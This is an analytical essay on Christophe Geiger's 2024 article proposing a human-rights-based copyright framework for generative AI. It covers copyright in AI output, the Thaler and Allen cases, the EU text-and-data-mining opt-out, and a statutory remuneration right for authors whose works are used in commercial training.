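# Christophe Geiger's Human Rights-Friendly Copyright Framework for Generative AI

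## The article and its argument from human rights

Christophe Geiger's *Elaborating a Human Rights-Friendly Copyright Framework for Generative AI* (2024) is a legal article on how copyright should treat generative AI, systems that produce text, images or music on request. Developers train these systems using software that picks up patterns from a very large collection of existing material. Much of that material is under copyright, which gives the maker of an original work, or whoever later acquires the maker's rights, control over copying it. Training involves making copies, often without permission, and the finished system can then compete with the people whose works were used to train it.

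Geiger is a professor of law at Luiss Guido Carli University in Rome and, when the article came out, was also president of ATRIP, an international association for teaching and research in intellectual property. The article appeared online in June 2024 in *IIC*, the International Review of Intellectual Property and Competition Law. Geiger considers whether anyone should own copyright in what an AI system produces, and on what terms developers may train on protected works. He argues from human rights law that output produced by a machine alone should get no copyright. He also argues that developers should be free to train on protected works without permission, but should have to pay the human authors when the training is commercial.

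Geiger's article depends on the distinction between human authors and rightsholders, which much of the public argument about AI and copyright treats as the same. An author is the person who made a work, while the rightsholder is whoever owns the copyright now, often a publisher, record label or film studio to which the author signed it over.

### Permission, free use and paid use

Suppose a novelist has sold the copyright in a novel to a publisher, and an AI company wants to train a model on the novel. The law can handle this in several ways.

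The law can give the publisher an exclusive right over training. The company then has to ask for permission, and the publisher can refuse or name a price. Whether the novelist receives any of that money depends on the contract with the publisher.

It can create a free exception, also called a limitation, which lets the company copy the novel without asking or paying. Many copyright systems treat short quotations this way.

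Legislators can instead create a statutory remuneration right, which Geiger calls a "limitation-based remuneration right". The company may copy works without permission but must pay for doing so. Because the duty to pay comes from a statute rather than a contract, the statute can also determine who receives the money. For example, it can direct payment to a novelist even if the publisher owns the copyright. This approach is familiar in Europe from the levies that fund payments to creators for private copying.

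### From treaty articles to a right to train

Geiger starts from human rights partly because they bind the legislature, so a copyright reform has to respect them. They also come with a method for resolving conflicts, the proportionality test, which is used to judge whether a restriction on one right goes further than the protection of another requires. He also distrusts the usual way of making copyright law because he thinks sectoral interests have too often prevailed.

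The article's argument draws on four human rights instruments. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948) is not itself a treaty. The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights (1966) is a treaty that binds the states that ratified it. The United States, home to several of the largest AI developers, has never ratified it. The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights binds the EU's institutions, and its member states when they apply EU law. The European Convention on Human Rights binds the members of the Council of Europe. The table groups the main provisions by subject.

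| What the provision protects | Where it stands | What Geiger draws from it |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom of expression, including artistic expression | Universal Declaration, Art. 19; EU Charter, Art. 11 | Developers may train without permission |
| Science and culture | Universal Declaration, Art. 27(1); Covenant, Art. 15(1)(a) and (b); EU Charter, Art. 13 | The same, with more force for research |
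| The author's moral and material interests | Universal Declaration, Art. 27(2); Covenant, Art. 15(1)(c) | Payment for commercial use, and a limited right to object |
| Property | Universal Declaration, Art. 17; EU Charter, Art. 17(2); European Convention, Protocol 1, Art. 1 | Payment for commercial use |

Geiger reads these provisions as all putting a human being at the centre. For the Covenant, he has good authority in *General Comment No. 17* (2006), where the UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, the expert body that monitors the Covenant, interprets Article 15(1)(c). The comment carries weight in interpretation but does not bind states. According to the Committee, only a natural person or a group of people can be an "author" under the article. Companies may own intellectual property, but their entitlements are not protected as human rights.

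The EU Charter is harder to fit into this argument because its Article 17(2) consists only of the words "Intellectual property shall be protected" and does not mention creators. Geiger concedes that one could read it as covering other owners too, but argues that courts must read it in the light of the author-centred international provisions and of the "social function" of intellectual property, by which he means that protection should extend only as far as it serves the public interest. On that reading, protection is triggered by human creativity rather than investment.

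The right to train comes from the first two rows of the table. Artists can use the outputs of generative systems, so training opens up unexplored forms of expression. The outputs can also advance science and the arts, and the right to science and culture covers such advances. Training that serves research is also supported by a fundamental right to research, which Geiger and Bernd Justin Jütte had pieced together from several human rights treaties in earlier work.

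Geiger states that an AI system has no freedom of expression. He also writes, quoting a paper he wrote with Vincenzo Iaia, that the flourishing of the AI industry is only "instrumental" to human artistic freedom. The company that trains a model therefore holds its permission on behalf of the artists and the public who stand to gain, so the right to train depends on generative AI helping human creativity on balance. Geiger accepts that many authors will face competition from these machines, but he does not say at what point the damage would outweigh the benefit and the right would lapse.

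Geiger's argument from human rights gives no further protection to machines or the people who operate them. In his account, no human right guarantees that a developer will recoup its investment in AI technology. His position on outputs follows from this reasoning: if protection follows human creativity, the amount of protection a work can receive depends on how much a human contributed.

### How payment replaces the power to forbid

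The provisions on authors' interests and on property require fair payment to an author when someone uses the work commercially, unless a competing human right justifies using it for free.

Geiger takes the override from the case law of the European Court of Human Rights. A use is likely to prevail over copyright when it is part of political, scientific or artistic debate, or informs the public about a matter of public concern, and when it leaves the core of that right intact. Such uses are central to free expression. They are free of charge today, and Geiger insists that they should always remain so.

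Many uses are less clear-cut, and for these, payment affects the balance between rights. Geiger quotes an argument he made in 2019 with Elena Izyumenko, a copyright scholar now in Amsterdam, that when the user pays, free expression conflicts less with the owner's property right and the use is more likely to be allowed. In slides for a November 2025 talk, Geiger (2025) wrote, "Free access does not mean access for free!" A developer that could not justify copying a million novels without payment may be able to justify copying them for a fee. The authors would be paid but could not refuse.

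Geiger treats artistic expression both as a use that must stay free and as a reason for allowing training, which leaves unclear why a developer should pay when a parodist does not. The likely reason is that the parodist is speaking, whereas the developer sells a tool that other people may later use to speak, so the developer's claim to free expression is indirect. That fits Geiger's remark about the industry's merely instrumental interest, though he does not draw this distinction explicitly. It would also suggest that an artist who trains a small model on other people's pictures for a single artwork might owe nothing. Geiger says only that it would make sense to differentiate by the purpose of the use and the kind of work.

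### Moral rights and the racist model

Moral rights protect an author's non-economic interests, and in many countries the author keeps them even when someone else owns the copyright. The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights takes the "moral interests" in Article 15(1)(c) to include recognition as the work's creator and the right to object to any distortion, mutilation or derogatory treatment that would harm the author's honour and reputation. Geiger also grounds moral rights in human dignity, privacy and what he calls the "negative" aspect of freedom of expression.

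Geiger therefore proposes a sliding scale, in which the weaker the human rights case for a particular act of training, the stronger the author's moral claim to oppose it. His example is a system trained to produce racist or discriminatory works. Free expression and the right to culture give such training little or no support, while the author whose work is used has a serious grievance and should be able to refuse. The case for training is strongest when it serves scientific research, and a moral objection there would rarely succeed.

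This moral right is the only veto the scheme leaves to authors, and it is a sensible one, because it covers cases in which payment would be an insult. Two things remain unclear. First, the scale depends on the purpose of the training, but a general-purpose model has no single purpose. The same system will write a eulogy or a racist pamphlet, depending on who asks. Second, near the end of the article, Geiger's list of outputs that an author might oppose includes those that are "explicitly unwanted". Taken literally, that would let any author block training by objecting beforehand, and the moral right would bring back the permission system he wants to abolish. He can hardly mean this, since his comparison with an ordinary moral rights violation, which he thinks is closest when the original work is recognisable in the output, suggests something much narrower.

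### Does a duty to pay for each use follow?

Geiger's most ambitious step is to infer from the author's "material interests" that every commercial use requires payment. Article 15(1)(c) of the Covenant gives everyone the right to "benefit from the protection" of the interests that result from their works. It does not mention payment, and *General Comment No. 17* interprets it rather modestly.

According to the UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, the article gives states considerable discretion in how they protect authors. The protection has to be effective, but it need not match the level or the means of present copyright law. Its economic purpose is to let authors enjoy an adequate standard of living, which a state can achieve through one-time payments or by giving the author an exclusive right for a limited period. When a state limits the author's right in the public interest,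 it may have to provide for compensation "under certain circumstances", which implies that in other circumstances it need not. On this reading, a novelist who received a decent advance might already have everything the Covenant guarantees, even if an AI company later trained on the novel without paying.

Other passages fit Geiger's argument much better. States must prevent the unauthorised use of works that modern technology makes easy to copy, and the Committee suggests they could do this through laws that require users to inform authors of "any use made of their productions" and to pay them adequately. This closely resembles Geiger's proposal, which came almost two decades later. But the Committee offers such laws as an example, alongside the collective administration of authors' rights. The compensation that states "must" ensure is also narrower, because it covers "unreasonable prejudice"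 from unauthorised use rather than all use.

One part of the General Comment could count against Geiger's proposal. Any limitation of the author's right must be the least restrictive one available, and the Committee applies a strong presumption against measures that reduce existing protection. Geiger would abolish the opt-out in EU law that lets rightsholders reserve their works from commercial training. An opponent could argue that keeping the opt-out would restrict authors less. Geiger would probably reply that the author seldom holds this power. He expects the big rightsholders to use it to bargain, leaving authors to renegotiate with their producers for a share. That is a good reply for an author who signed the copyright away years ago, but a much weaker one for an illustrator who still owns every drawing and does not want them in a training set.

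The property provisions cannot support the rest of the argument. The Strasbourg court treats intellectual property as part of the human right to property, an area that has expanded considerably in recent years, according to the abstract of a 2026 article by Izyumenko listed by the University of Amsterdam's Institute for Information Law (IViR). But the property clause of the European Convention protects "every natural or legal person", so a record label can rely on it as well as a songwriter can. The court has also long held that the clause protects what people already own and gives no right to acquire anything new. A songwriter who assigned all the economic rights to a label therefore has little left for the clause to protect, and any property claim over a developer's training on the song would belong to the label.

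For authors who have sold their copyright, the duty to pay therefore has to rest on Article 27(2) of the Universal Declaration and Article 15(1)(c) of the Covenant, which support it as a guarantee of livelihood. Geiger also quotes a 2014 report in which Farida Shaheed, then the UN's special rapporteur on cultural rights, likewise wrote that states must design copyright rules to promote creators' "ability to earn a livelihood". This comes close to a right to be paid for each commercial use, but is not quite one.

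Geiger seems aware of this gap. In a passage carried over from his earlier work, he calls the creator's right to remuneration "overarching and unwritten". He wants legislators to write it into law, either through mandatory rules on authors' contracts or as statutory remuneration rights, and he thinks judges could meanwhile use it to interpret existing law or even apply it as a general principle. This is persuasive as advice to a legislature, because a state that lets companies train for profit on living authors' works, and takes away any power to refuse, has to do something about those authors' incomes, and paying them is the obvious answer. But a judge would need firmer support than the General Comment gives to enforce the right against a company that has obeyed every written law.

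### Izyumenko's objection

In October 2026 Izyumenko, an assistant professor at IViR, published a 15-page paper titled "A Human Right to AI Remuneration?" She knows Geiger's approach well, because the year before they had published an 876-page commentary on how Europe's highest courts handle intellectual property and human rights. According to Rijo (2026), in *AI licensing fees may bypass creators, University of Amsterdam paper argues*, she worries that people may defend payments for AI training in the name of creators' human rights while creators end up with "little or nothing".

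Publishers, labels and studios acquire the economic rights from creators through assignments and licences. If the law strengthens copyright against AI companies, the licence fees go first to these intermediaries, without any guarantee that they will pass the money on. Izyumenko criticises a European Parliament resolution of March 2026, which called widespread copyright violations by AI providers a clear violation of "creators' fundamental rights". She also cites an industry body, the Canadian Copyright Institute, which told the World Intellectual Property Organization in 2020 that "copyright is a human right". In her view, such statements confuse the human right in Article 15(1)(c), which belongs to creators, with copyright, whose holder may not be the creator.

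Other markets give creators reason to worry. Senftleben and Izyumenko (2025), in *Author remuneration in the streaming age*, observe that industry rightsholders control access to music and film on streaming platforms, and that creators often do not benefit as revenue grows. *Remuneration for AI Training*, a study of journalism, describes the same risk under the EU's current rules, where training income would benefit media companies with large archives while individual journalists might not get an appropriate share.

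Izyumenko's distinction between creators and copyright holders, if anything, strengthens Geiger's case against relying on licences. He made the same point in 2024, when he warned that licensing would enrich the big rightsholders, and it is a main reason why he wants a statutory payment that goes directly to authors.

Other parts of her paper are closer to his position. She asks what invoking creators' human rights requires of a payment scheme, beyond securing revenue for intermediaries. Geiger's answer is payment for commercial use, which the General Comment only partly supports. His reliance on the property provisions is also open to challenge, because creators and copyright holders share the right to property, so it doesn't distinguish between them. Geiger cites Europe's existing remunerated exceptions as proof that such payments work, but he admits that the private copying levies currently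 benefit rightsholders as well as authors. Infojustice, summarising a talk he gave in June 2025, mentions schemes that split the revenue evenly between authors and producers. A law that gave all the revenue to authors would depart from that model.

Izyumenko also examines two remedies, a general levy on AI to fund culture and a "residual" right that would secure each creator a small payment by law. Rijo reports that she finds a weakness in each, and the General Comment suggests what those weaknesses might be. Article 15(1)(c) protects only the interests that result directly from an author's own works, so a levy that pays for festivals and grants may never reach the people whose works the developers used. A residual payment does reach them, but its size is a problem because the material interest that the Covenant protects is an adequate standard of living. Geiger's remuneration right resembles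 the residual payment and has the same problem. If a developer trained on the works of several million authors and the law awarded each of them a few euros a year, the developer would have paid for its commercial use, but hardly any of those authors would be noticeably better off.

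## Whether AI output should be protected by copyright

The human rights argument makes protection depend on human creativity, and Geiger finds that existing copyright law already works similarly. The law requires a "work", and the work must be original. Legislation rarely defines a work, but lawyers generally accept that a human has to be involved in making it. For originality, the Court of Justice of the EU requires "the author's own intellectual creation", which implies creative choices. Geiger concludes that a picture made entirely by an AI system has no copyright. He notes one exception, a British statute of 1988 that gives copyright to computer-generated works without a human author and treats whoever made the necessary arrangements as the author. Critics he cites find this incoherent, since the same statute requires originality.

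A person who uses AI as a tool, however, can make creative choices. Photographers have always relied on what the camera does automatically, and when Marcel Duchamp exhibited a urinal he had bought in a shop, the creative act was choosing it. Geiger divides the creative process into conception, execution and "redaction" (selecting, editing and finishing), following a study for the European Commission led by the copyright scholar Bernt Hugenholtz. Even if the machine does all of the execution, the person can still be creative before and after it. Several scholars therefore see no need for new legislation.

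### The human authorship rule in the courts

The computer scientist Stephen Thaler tested the rule by asking the U.S. Copyright Office to register a picture called "A Recent Entrance to Paradise" with his AI system as its only author. The Office refused, and a federal district court upheld the refusal in 2023. Geiger calls the system DABUS, but its name in the court records is the Creativity Machine.

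A federal appeals court did the same in 2025. It pointed out that American copyright normally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, and that some rights pass to a widow, widower or children. Geiger similarly observes in a footnote that a machine does not die. On March 2, 2026, the Supreme Court declined without comment to hear the case (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*). That is not a ruling on the merits. The Court can still take up human authorship in a later case (Morgan Lewis, 2026, *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted*).

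The appeals court ruled against Thaler, but in a passage quoted in the National Constitution Center's *Federal court rules artificial intelligence machines can't claim copyright authorship*, it said that people can still get copyright in work made with the help of AI, provided that the author is a person and not the machine. How much that person has to contribute is a harder question.

The US Copyright Office had already considered copyright in AI output in February 2023, when it reviewed *Zarya of the Dawn*, a graphic novel illustrated with Midjourney, which makes pictures from written prompts. The Office registered the text and the selection and arrangement of words and pictures, but not the individual illustrations.

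The dispute over "Théâtre D'opéra Spatial" is ongoing. Jason Allen made the picture with Midjourney and won a prize at the Colorado State Fair in 2022. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how he worked. Allen entered prompts at least 624 times, and Midjourney returned four pictures each time. He chose one, asked for variations and picked a favourite, which he retouched in Photoshop and enlarged with other software. Then he applied to register the whole picture as his own.

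The Copyright Office offered to register Allen's own changes if he disclaimed the picture that Midjourney had generated, and it refused registration in September 2023 only after he declined. Geiger summarises the refusal as a finding of too much "machine" and not enough "human", which makes it sound like a test of proportions.

Allen sued, and according to Law360's *Allen v. Perlmutter*, he compares using Midjourney to using a camera. The Office compares him to a client who commissions a picture. American courts have held that someone who merely tells a programmer what the software should do is not its author. The Office also argues that Midjourney's training data and the random noise it starts from determine most of what appears in each picture. The Office's comparison is better because a camera records the scene the photographer framed, while Allen could not see his picture until Midjourney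 produced it. The 624 attempts do not help either side much, because they could show persistence or a lack of control, and a wildlife photographer may also take 600 pictures to get a good one. The court had not yet ruled when Romano Law published *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* in July 2026.

In November 2023, however, the Beijing Internet Court held in *Li v. Liu* that the user of an image generator owned copyright in the resulting image, because he had made "a certain degree of intellectual investment" in choosing and arranging prompts and settings. Geiger calls the decision "extremely worrying", because almost anyone who takes some trouble over a prompt could meet this standard. He adds that it comes from a low-level court and that higher courts may not follow it.

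The American position has hardly changed since Geiger wrote. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025) is its main statement on AI output, and the New York State Bar Association's *Assessing Human Authorship in AI-Generated Works* lists the conclusions. The Office found that prompts alone do not give users enough control to make them authors of the output, though it limits this finding to technology generally available at the time. People can have copyright in their own work where it remains perceptible in the output, in a creative selection or arrangement of material in the output, and in creative modifications of it.

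This still allows artists to register many works made with AI. *Copyright Head Touts 6,000 Registrations Of Human-AI Works* (Schliep, 2026) reports that by April 2026 the Office had issued more than 6,000 registrations for works that include AI-generated material. But the boundary is still disputed. In May 2026, Currier (2026) relayed a report that Ankit Sahni had sued, through his company, over the Office's refusal to register an image combining a photograph with Van Gogh's *Starry Night*.

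### The case for protecting machine output

Ryan Abbott, the lawyer who represented Thaler, and Elizabeth Rothman argue for protection in a 2023 article that Geiger quotes several times. They say copyright in the output would motivate people "upstream of the creative act" to develop and use creative AI, which would give the public more works. They also object to defining creativity as something only humans do. Scientists and philosophers do not agree on what creativity is, so Abbott and Rothman think the law should not assume that machines lack it.

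Other scholars would leave copyright to humans and create a separate right for whoever invests in the output. Record producers already have a right of this kind in their recordings, alongside the songwriter's copyright. The precedent for some proposals is the EU's database right, which protects investment in a database even when its contents aren't creatively arranged. Supporters expect a separate right to encourage investment and protect competition. Geiger observes that copyright's term of 70 years after death makes sense only for a human author, and that a right meant to make an investment profitable could be very short.

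### Geiger's replies

Geiger first replies that an AI system needs no incentive, because it produces whatever people ask for, as often as they ask, without food, sleep or inspiration. This is true, but it does not answer Abbott and Rothman, who are concerned with incentives for the people behind the system.

Geiger replies that they want to use copyright to protect investment. He dislikes the assumption, which he calls almost "Pavlovian", that anyone who invests must receive an intellectual property right. He also cites a 2022 study for the European Commission, which found that creative businesses already used AI tools widely and seemed to need no further exclusive right to do so. The U.S. Copyright Office likewise concluded in January 2025 that nobody had made the case for a new right. This evidence is more persuasive than the remark about sleep. Geiger's argument also answers their point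 about creativity, although he does not spell this out. It does not require a definition of creativity, since even a truly creative machine would have no human rights for copyright to protect.

Geiger's second reply is that AI systems can generate enormous numbers of works quickly and cheaply, and if all of them had copyright, human creators might have less room to work in. He admits that studies of this effect were lacking. The danger is also less direct than he suggests. Copyright forbids copying, so a composer who independently writes a melody that a machine has already produced does not infringe. But she may still have to convince a court that she never heard the earlier melody, and with millions of protected melodies online, somebody could nearly always find one that resembles hers. The harm would come mostly from legal threats, which would most hurt people who cannot afford a lawyer.

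Geiger's best evidence against a new right in AI output is the database right, which the EU created in 1996 to encourage the production of databases. He cites evaluations from 2005 and 2018, neither of which found a proven economic benefit. The right survived anyway, partly because the database industry did not want to lose it. Geiger infers that an intellectual property right is almost impossible to repeal once it exists. The evaluations do not show that a right in AI output would fail too, since images and databases are different markets. But legislators could easily add the right later and would struggle to repeal it, which is a good reason to ask its supporters for evidence first. If legislators want to encourage AI-generated works, Geiger would rather they widen the exceptions that let developers copy works for automated analysis.

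### How much human input is enough?

Geiger wants a stricter rule than courts usually apply. He would grant copyright only when a person's creative contribution to the finished work is "predominant", meaning it outweighs the machine's. The person claiming copyright would have to prove this by showing clearly that the machine served strictly as a tool.

Suppose an illustrator wants a picture of a harbour at dusk. She writes 60 prompts, receives 240 pictures and selects one. She then repaints about a third of it by hand, replacing the figures in the foreground with fishermen of her own design. The sky, water and town remain as the AI generated them.

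Under the U.S. Copyright Office's approach, she gets no copyright for writing the prompts or picking a favourite image. The fishermen easily qualify for protection, because American law requires only "some minimal degree of creativity". She can register the picture if she disclaims the rest of it. She could then sue someone for copying the fishermen, but not for copying only the sky.

A European court might give her more protection. Geiger acknowledges that judges often find originality in works with a very slight personal touch. They could count her choices at the conception and redaction stages, and perhaps treat the whole picture as hers. Geiger also quotes the American scholar Pamela Samuelson and her colleagues, who go almost as far. They argue that refining a series of prompts and choosing among the results could be enough to make someone an author.

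Geiger's threshold requires comparing the illustrator's share with the machine's, but he does not say what to measure. The machine's share is larger by area, but the illustrator's might be larger by effort or by what a viewer would notice first. His own example of Duchamp complicates the comparison, because if choosing a urinal can be a creative act, choosing one picture out of 240 should count toward the illustrator's share. He also mentions Refik Anadol's "Unsupervised", which the Museum of Modern Art in New York acquired. Anadol's team trained an AI system on the museum's archives and other sources to produce constantly changing images. Geiger expects someone to challenge the copyright in works like this, but does not say how his test would apply.

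Read literally, the test denies the illustrator copyright even in the fishermen she painted herself if she fails it. Under ordinary copyright law, by contrast, a translator can own the copyright in a translation even though the plot and characters come from the novelist. The result also conflicts with Geiger's premise that protection follows human creativity, since the illustrator created the fishermen. If she repaints two thirds of the picture and passes, the threshold may be too generous, because she might then own the copyright in the machine-generated sky as well. Geiger says only that the scope of protection would need close examination.

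He rightly worries that people could make trivial edits to a machine's picture and claim copyright in all of it. But the Office's method also addresses this, by separating the person's contributions from the machine's, and it seems the better rule. A human-centred view of copyright does not require his threshold either. Bak (2025), in *Fox, hedgehog, human, machine*, also places the human author at the centre and denies copyright to fully autonomous output, but would allow it when people provide sufficiently detailed input and make creative choices that shape the result.

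Putting the burden of proof on the claimant is easier to defend, because she knows how she made the picture and can keep her drafts. But it helps only once somebody suspects that AI was involved. Allen's application did not mention AI, and the Copyright Office found out because the picture had received national press coverage. In the United States, a registration certificate also creates a presumption that the copyright is valid, so an applicant who conceals the use of AI starts with an advantage.

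Geiger also suggests that legislators could exclude AI-generated content "as such", meaning in its "raw, unaltered form". His model is Article 52 of the European Patent Convention, under which computer programs, among other things, are not considered inventions "as such". He hopes a similar clause would stop judges from abandoning the unwritten rule of human authorship.

This model is surprising because Geiger complains earlier in the same article about the legal uncertainty over software patents and the European Patent Office's unclear practice. The words "as such" cause much of that uncertainty. The Office grants patents for software that has a further technical effect, because it then counts as more than a program as such. A copyright claimant could similarly argue that a retouched picture is no longer raw output. The clause would confirm that Thaler loses, but it would do little to decide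 cases like Allen's.

### Output that copies an existing work

AI output that has no copyright of its own can still infringe someone else's. Geiger writes little about this in his article beyond treating offensive or unwanted output as a matter of moral rights. He was clearer in Munich in November 2025, two days after a court there ruled against OpenAI over song lyrics in *GEMA v. OpenAI*. In the slides, *Towards a statutory remuneration right for GenAI training for commercial purposes* (2025), he writes that infringing outputs "can still be prosecuted" and gives copies of parts of a protected work as his example. An output too close to the original may also infringe the right to control adaptations, although the exceptions for parody and pastiche can excuse some uses.

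The right to train would therefore not allow a developer to sell copies of the novels it trained on. But most output does not reproduce any particular work. A new song in the style of a famous singer may compete with her records without copying a melody or a line of lyrics, and an infringement claim would then usually fail.

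## The proposal to pay authors for training, and the paper with Vincenzo Iaia

Geiger proposes charging for AI training to address competition from non-infringing output. In the EU, this would mean changing an exception in the 2019 Directive on Copyright in the Digital Single Market (the CDSM Directive).

### What EU law allows now

The directive has two exceptions for text and data mining (TDM), the automated analysis of large bodies of text, images or other data. Article 3 lets research organisations and cultural heritage institutions, such as universities and museums, copy works to mine them for scientific research, and rightsholders cannot opt out.

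Anyone, including a company, can rely on Article 4 without paying if they have lawful access to the works and keep the copies only for as long as the mining requires. But Article 4(3) lets a rightsholder opt out by expressly reserving the work "in an appropriate manner", which for online material means something like a machine-readable notice. A company that wants to mine a reserved work needs a licence.

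The directive does not mention generative AI, but the EU's AI Act of 2024 requires providers of general-purpose AI models to have a policy for identifying and respecting opt-outs made under the directive. Providers must also publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content they used for training.

Lawyers still disagree about whether Article 4 covers the training of generative AI. The European Copyright Society (ECS, 2025), a group of academics, listed the scope of the TDM exception first among the issues the EU urgently needed to consider. Bitkom's *Update on AI & Copyright* (2026), a paper from Germany's digital industry association, assumes that Article 4 applies, but in July 2026 Bitkom was still waiting for the Court of Justice to clarify the point in *Like Company v. Google*. Geiger warns in his Munich slides that if training falls outside the TDM exceptions altogether, universities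 could not rely on Article 3 for it either.

### Why Geiger wants to abolish the opt-out

Geiger reports that the preparatory documents for the directive never discuss generative AI, and he concludes that legislators overlooked it. He was therefore surprised in March 2023 when Thierry Breton, then a European Commissioner, told the European Parliament that art made by AI needed no specific legislation because the TDM exceptions already struck a balance. Geiger's objection became somewhat weaker a year later, when legislators did consider generative AI and kept the opt-out. He replies that the Commission's original proposal for the AI Act contained nothing on copyright, and that the EU added the provisions late, without the open and evidence-based debate he wants. The lack of such a debate is a good reason to review the rule, but it does not show that the rule is wrong.

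He also finds Article 4 unclear about when someone has lawful access to a work online, what counts as a valid machine-readable reservation, and whether the author or the current owner should decide whether to make one. A novelist and her publisher, for example, may well disagree.

His main objections are economic. Clearing the rights to the enormous number of works a developer needs would be a "licensing nightmare", and only the largest technology companies could afford it. In a short 2025 article for CEPA, a think tank in Washington, Geiger adds that developers might turn to works from places without such rules, so their models would underrepresent Europe's languages and cultures. Some early evidence supports his worry that licence fees may not reach authors. According to Geiger, AI companies and publishers signed many of the first deals without the creators' consent.

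Opt-outs can spread quickly. In October 2023 the French music society SACEM announced that it would opt out on behalf of all its 200,000 members, and SAIF, a French society for visual artists, later did the same. Geiger thinks other societies will probably follow, which could make Article 4 rather ineffective.

SACEM is a weaker example of authors losing out, though. Its members include songwriters and composers as well as publishers, and as a collecting society it pays its author members directly under its own rules. If SACEM sold a training licence, songwriters could receive a share without renegotiating their contracts. The danger Geiger describes is much greater when a film studio or book publisher licenses its own catalogue.

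Start-ups can currently train for free on any accessible work that hasn't been reserved. Geiger's scheme would abolish the opt-out, so they could use reserved works too, but they would have to pay for both kinds. Whether they end up better off depends on the rate.

### The paid exception

Geiger recommends replacing the opt-out with an exception for training and a statutory remuneration right that benefits only authors. Collecting societies would manage the right, perhaps under a mandatory system, so that legislators could introduce the scheme quickly. Preferably, an independent body would monitor the rates to keep them from seriously hindering start-ups.

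Geiger argues that the rules should vary by purpose and kind of work. He quotes James Love, a campaigner on intellectual property, who says that losing a popular song from a dataset over a licensing dispute matters less than losing an important scientific paper. Geiger does not want publishers to control training for research at all, and by November 2025 he was proposing a broader Article 3.

Geiger, Giancarlo Frosio and Oleksandr Bulayenko had already proposed a statutory payment for commercial TDM in 2018, before the current AI systems existed. They had in mind businesses such as brokers that search large collections for their customers.

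Geiger also suggests a wider paid exception for creative reuse, which he first proposed in 2017. For example, a musician could sample an old record without asking, and the original author would receive a payment. In a later version, he limits the payment to online commercial uses. The exception would help artists who cannot find or persuade a rightsholder. But it would also take away the original author's power to refuse, even when asking that one person for permission may be feasible. The argument that there are too many licences to obtain is much stronger for AI training than for a single sample.

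Geiger calls his proposals preliminary and leaves much of the design open. He gives no rate, and does not say whether developers would pay once for the training or every year that the model earns money. He does not explain what would happen to existing models, or whether authors outside the EU would be paid. The word "commercial" also needs a definition, because a company can later turn a university's research model into a product.

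### The private copying model and its sums

Geiger's main precedent is the private copying levy. EU law allows member states to let people copy works for private use if rightsholders receive fair compensation. Many countries collect this compensation by adding a charge to the price of phones, tablets and other devices that can store copies. Collecting societies then distribute the money.

According to a study by organisations representing collecting societies, which Geiger cites, these levies raised EUR 1,046 million worldwide in 2018, of which about EUR 1,019 million came from Europe. Authors receive only part of this, but Geiger says legislators could give them a larger share, or all of the money, under a scheme for AI.

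The comparison is less helpful on enforcement. A collecting society can claim the levy on a phone in the country where a shop sells it, but developers can train a model anywhere. This is one reason the copyright scholar Martin Senftleben prefers a levy on output.

As an invented example of what authors might receive, suppose a developer earns EUR 100 million a year from a music generator and the law requires it to pay 2% of that revenue. A collecting society divides the EUR 2 million equally among 200,000 authors, as many as SACEM has members. Each author gets EUR 10 a year, before the society deducts its costs. If half the money went to publishers, as happens under some levy schemes, each author would get EUR 5.

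Paying each of them EUR 1,000 would take twice the developer's revenue. The scheme could raise authors' incomes substantially only if the revenue it drew on were many times larger and the number of authors sharing the payments did not grow as fast.

### How "The Forgotten Creator" differs

*The Forgotten Creator* (Geiger and Iaia, 2024), a nine-page paper, proposes the same kind of payment. Vincenzo Iaia is a copyright scholar who was then also at Luiss. In October 2023 Geiger and Iaia summarised their main findings in *Generative AI, Digital Constitutionalism and Copyright*, a two-part post on the Kluwer Copyright Blog. The table compares that summary with the article in *IIC*.

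| Point | Geiger and Iaia's summary | The *IIC* article |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The proposal concerns training only | Training, and copyright in the output |
| Opt-out | Replace it with a statutory payment for commercial training | The same |
| Precedents | German levy of 1965, Italian law on engineering projects, US statutory licences | Private copying levies, with recent figures |
| Recipients | Authors, though the wording varies | Authors only |
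| Amount | Developers share their revenue with authors | Adjust it to the sector's economics and authors' possible losses |
| Main worry about distribution | Stars may take most of the money | Producers may take most of the money |

In the second part of the post, Geiger and Iaia explain that Germany introduced the first private copying levy in its 1965 Copyright Act because people were copying works in places where rightsholders could neither monitor them nor enforce their rights. Geiger and Iaia see the same problem in AI training, and the comparison is good because an illustrator usually cannot tell whether a developer has copied her drawings.

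Their less familiar precedent is Article 99 of Italy's copyright law, which covers engineering projects that solve a technical problem in an original way. For 20 years after filing the plans, the engineer can claim fair compensation from anyone who carries out the project for profit without permission. Italy limited the engineer's control in this way to encourage technical progress. Article 99 is closer to Geiger's proposal than the levy is, because a commercial user pays the person who did the creative work. But someone who builds a bridge from an engineer's plans knows whose plans they are, whereas an AI developer may have copied millions of works by people it cannot identify.

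Discussing a draft of the AI Act's transparency rules in the first part of their paper, Geiger and Iaia doubt that developers could list every protected work and its owner, because there is no compulsory copyright register and the available ownership data are poor. But their own scheme needs much of the same information. Collecting societies could use estimates, but payments would then match actual use less closely, and the societies could easily miss authors who aren't members of any society.

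Geiger and Iaia write that developers should share their revenue with the authors whose works they used. Elsewhere in the summary, however, they refer to fair remuneration for "copyright holders", and when they describe levies that pay both groups, they don't object to the split. The *IIC* article clearly reserves the payment for authors.

They also worry that famous artists would benefit most, since many users ask for imitations of well-known styles. They call for empirical studies and expect collecting societies to redistribute some of the money to less popular creators. *Time to (Finally) Reinstall the Author in EU Copyright Law* (Geiger, Scalzini and Bossi, 2025) cites a survey in which the top tenth of writers earned about 47% of all writers' income. If the EUR 2 million in the invented example were split that way, the top tenth would get EUR 47 each and everyone else just under EUR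 6.

The *IIC* article could make this problem worse. When discussing how to set the payment, Geiger says he suspects that training on very successful works produces more profitable output, though he wants studies to check this. Payments based on commercial success would reward the stars, while payments that favoured niche creators would correspond less closely to the losses that Geiger also wants to take into account. He does not say which aim should prevail.

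The *IIC* article reuses the joint paper's human rights argument for a paid exception and its criticism of a French bill from September 2023. That bill would have given rightsholders control over training and made the creators of the training works the output's legal authors. Geiger mainly adds the analysis of copyright in output and the proposal on creative reuse. He also adds the author's moral right to object, which the summary of the joint paper does not mention.

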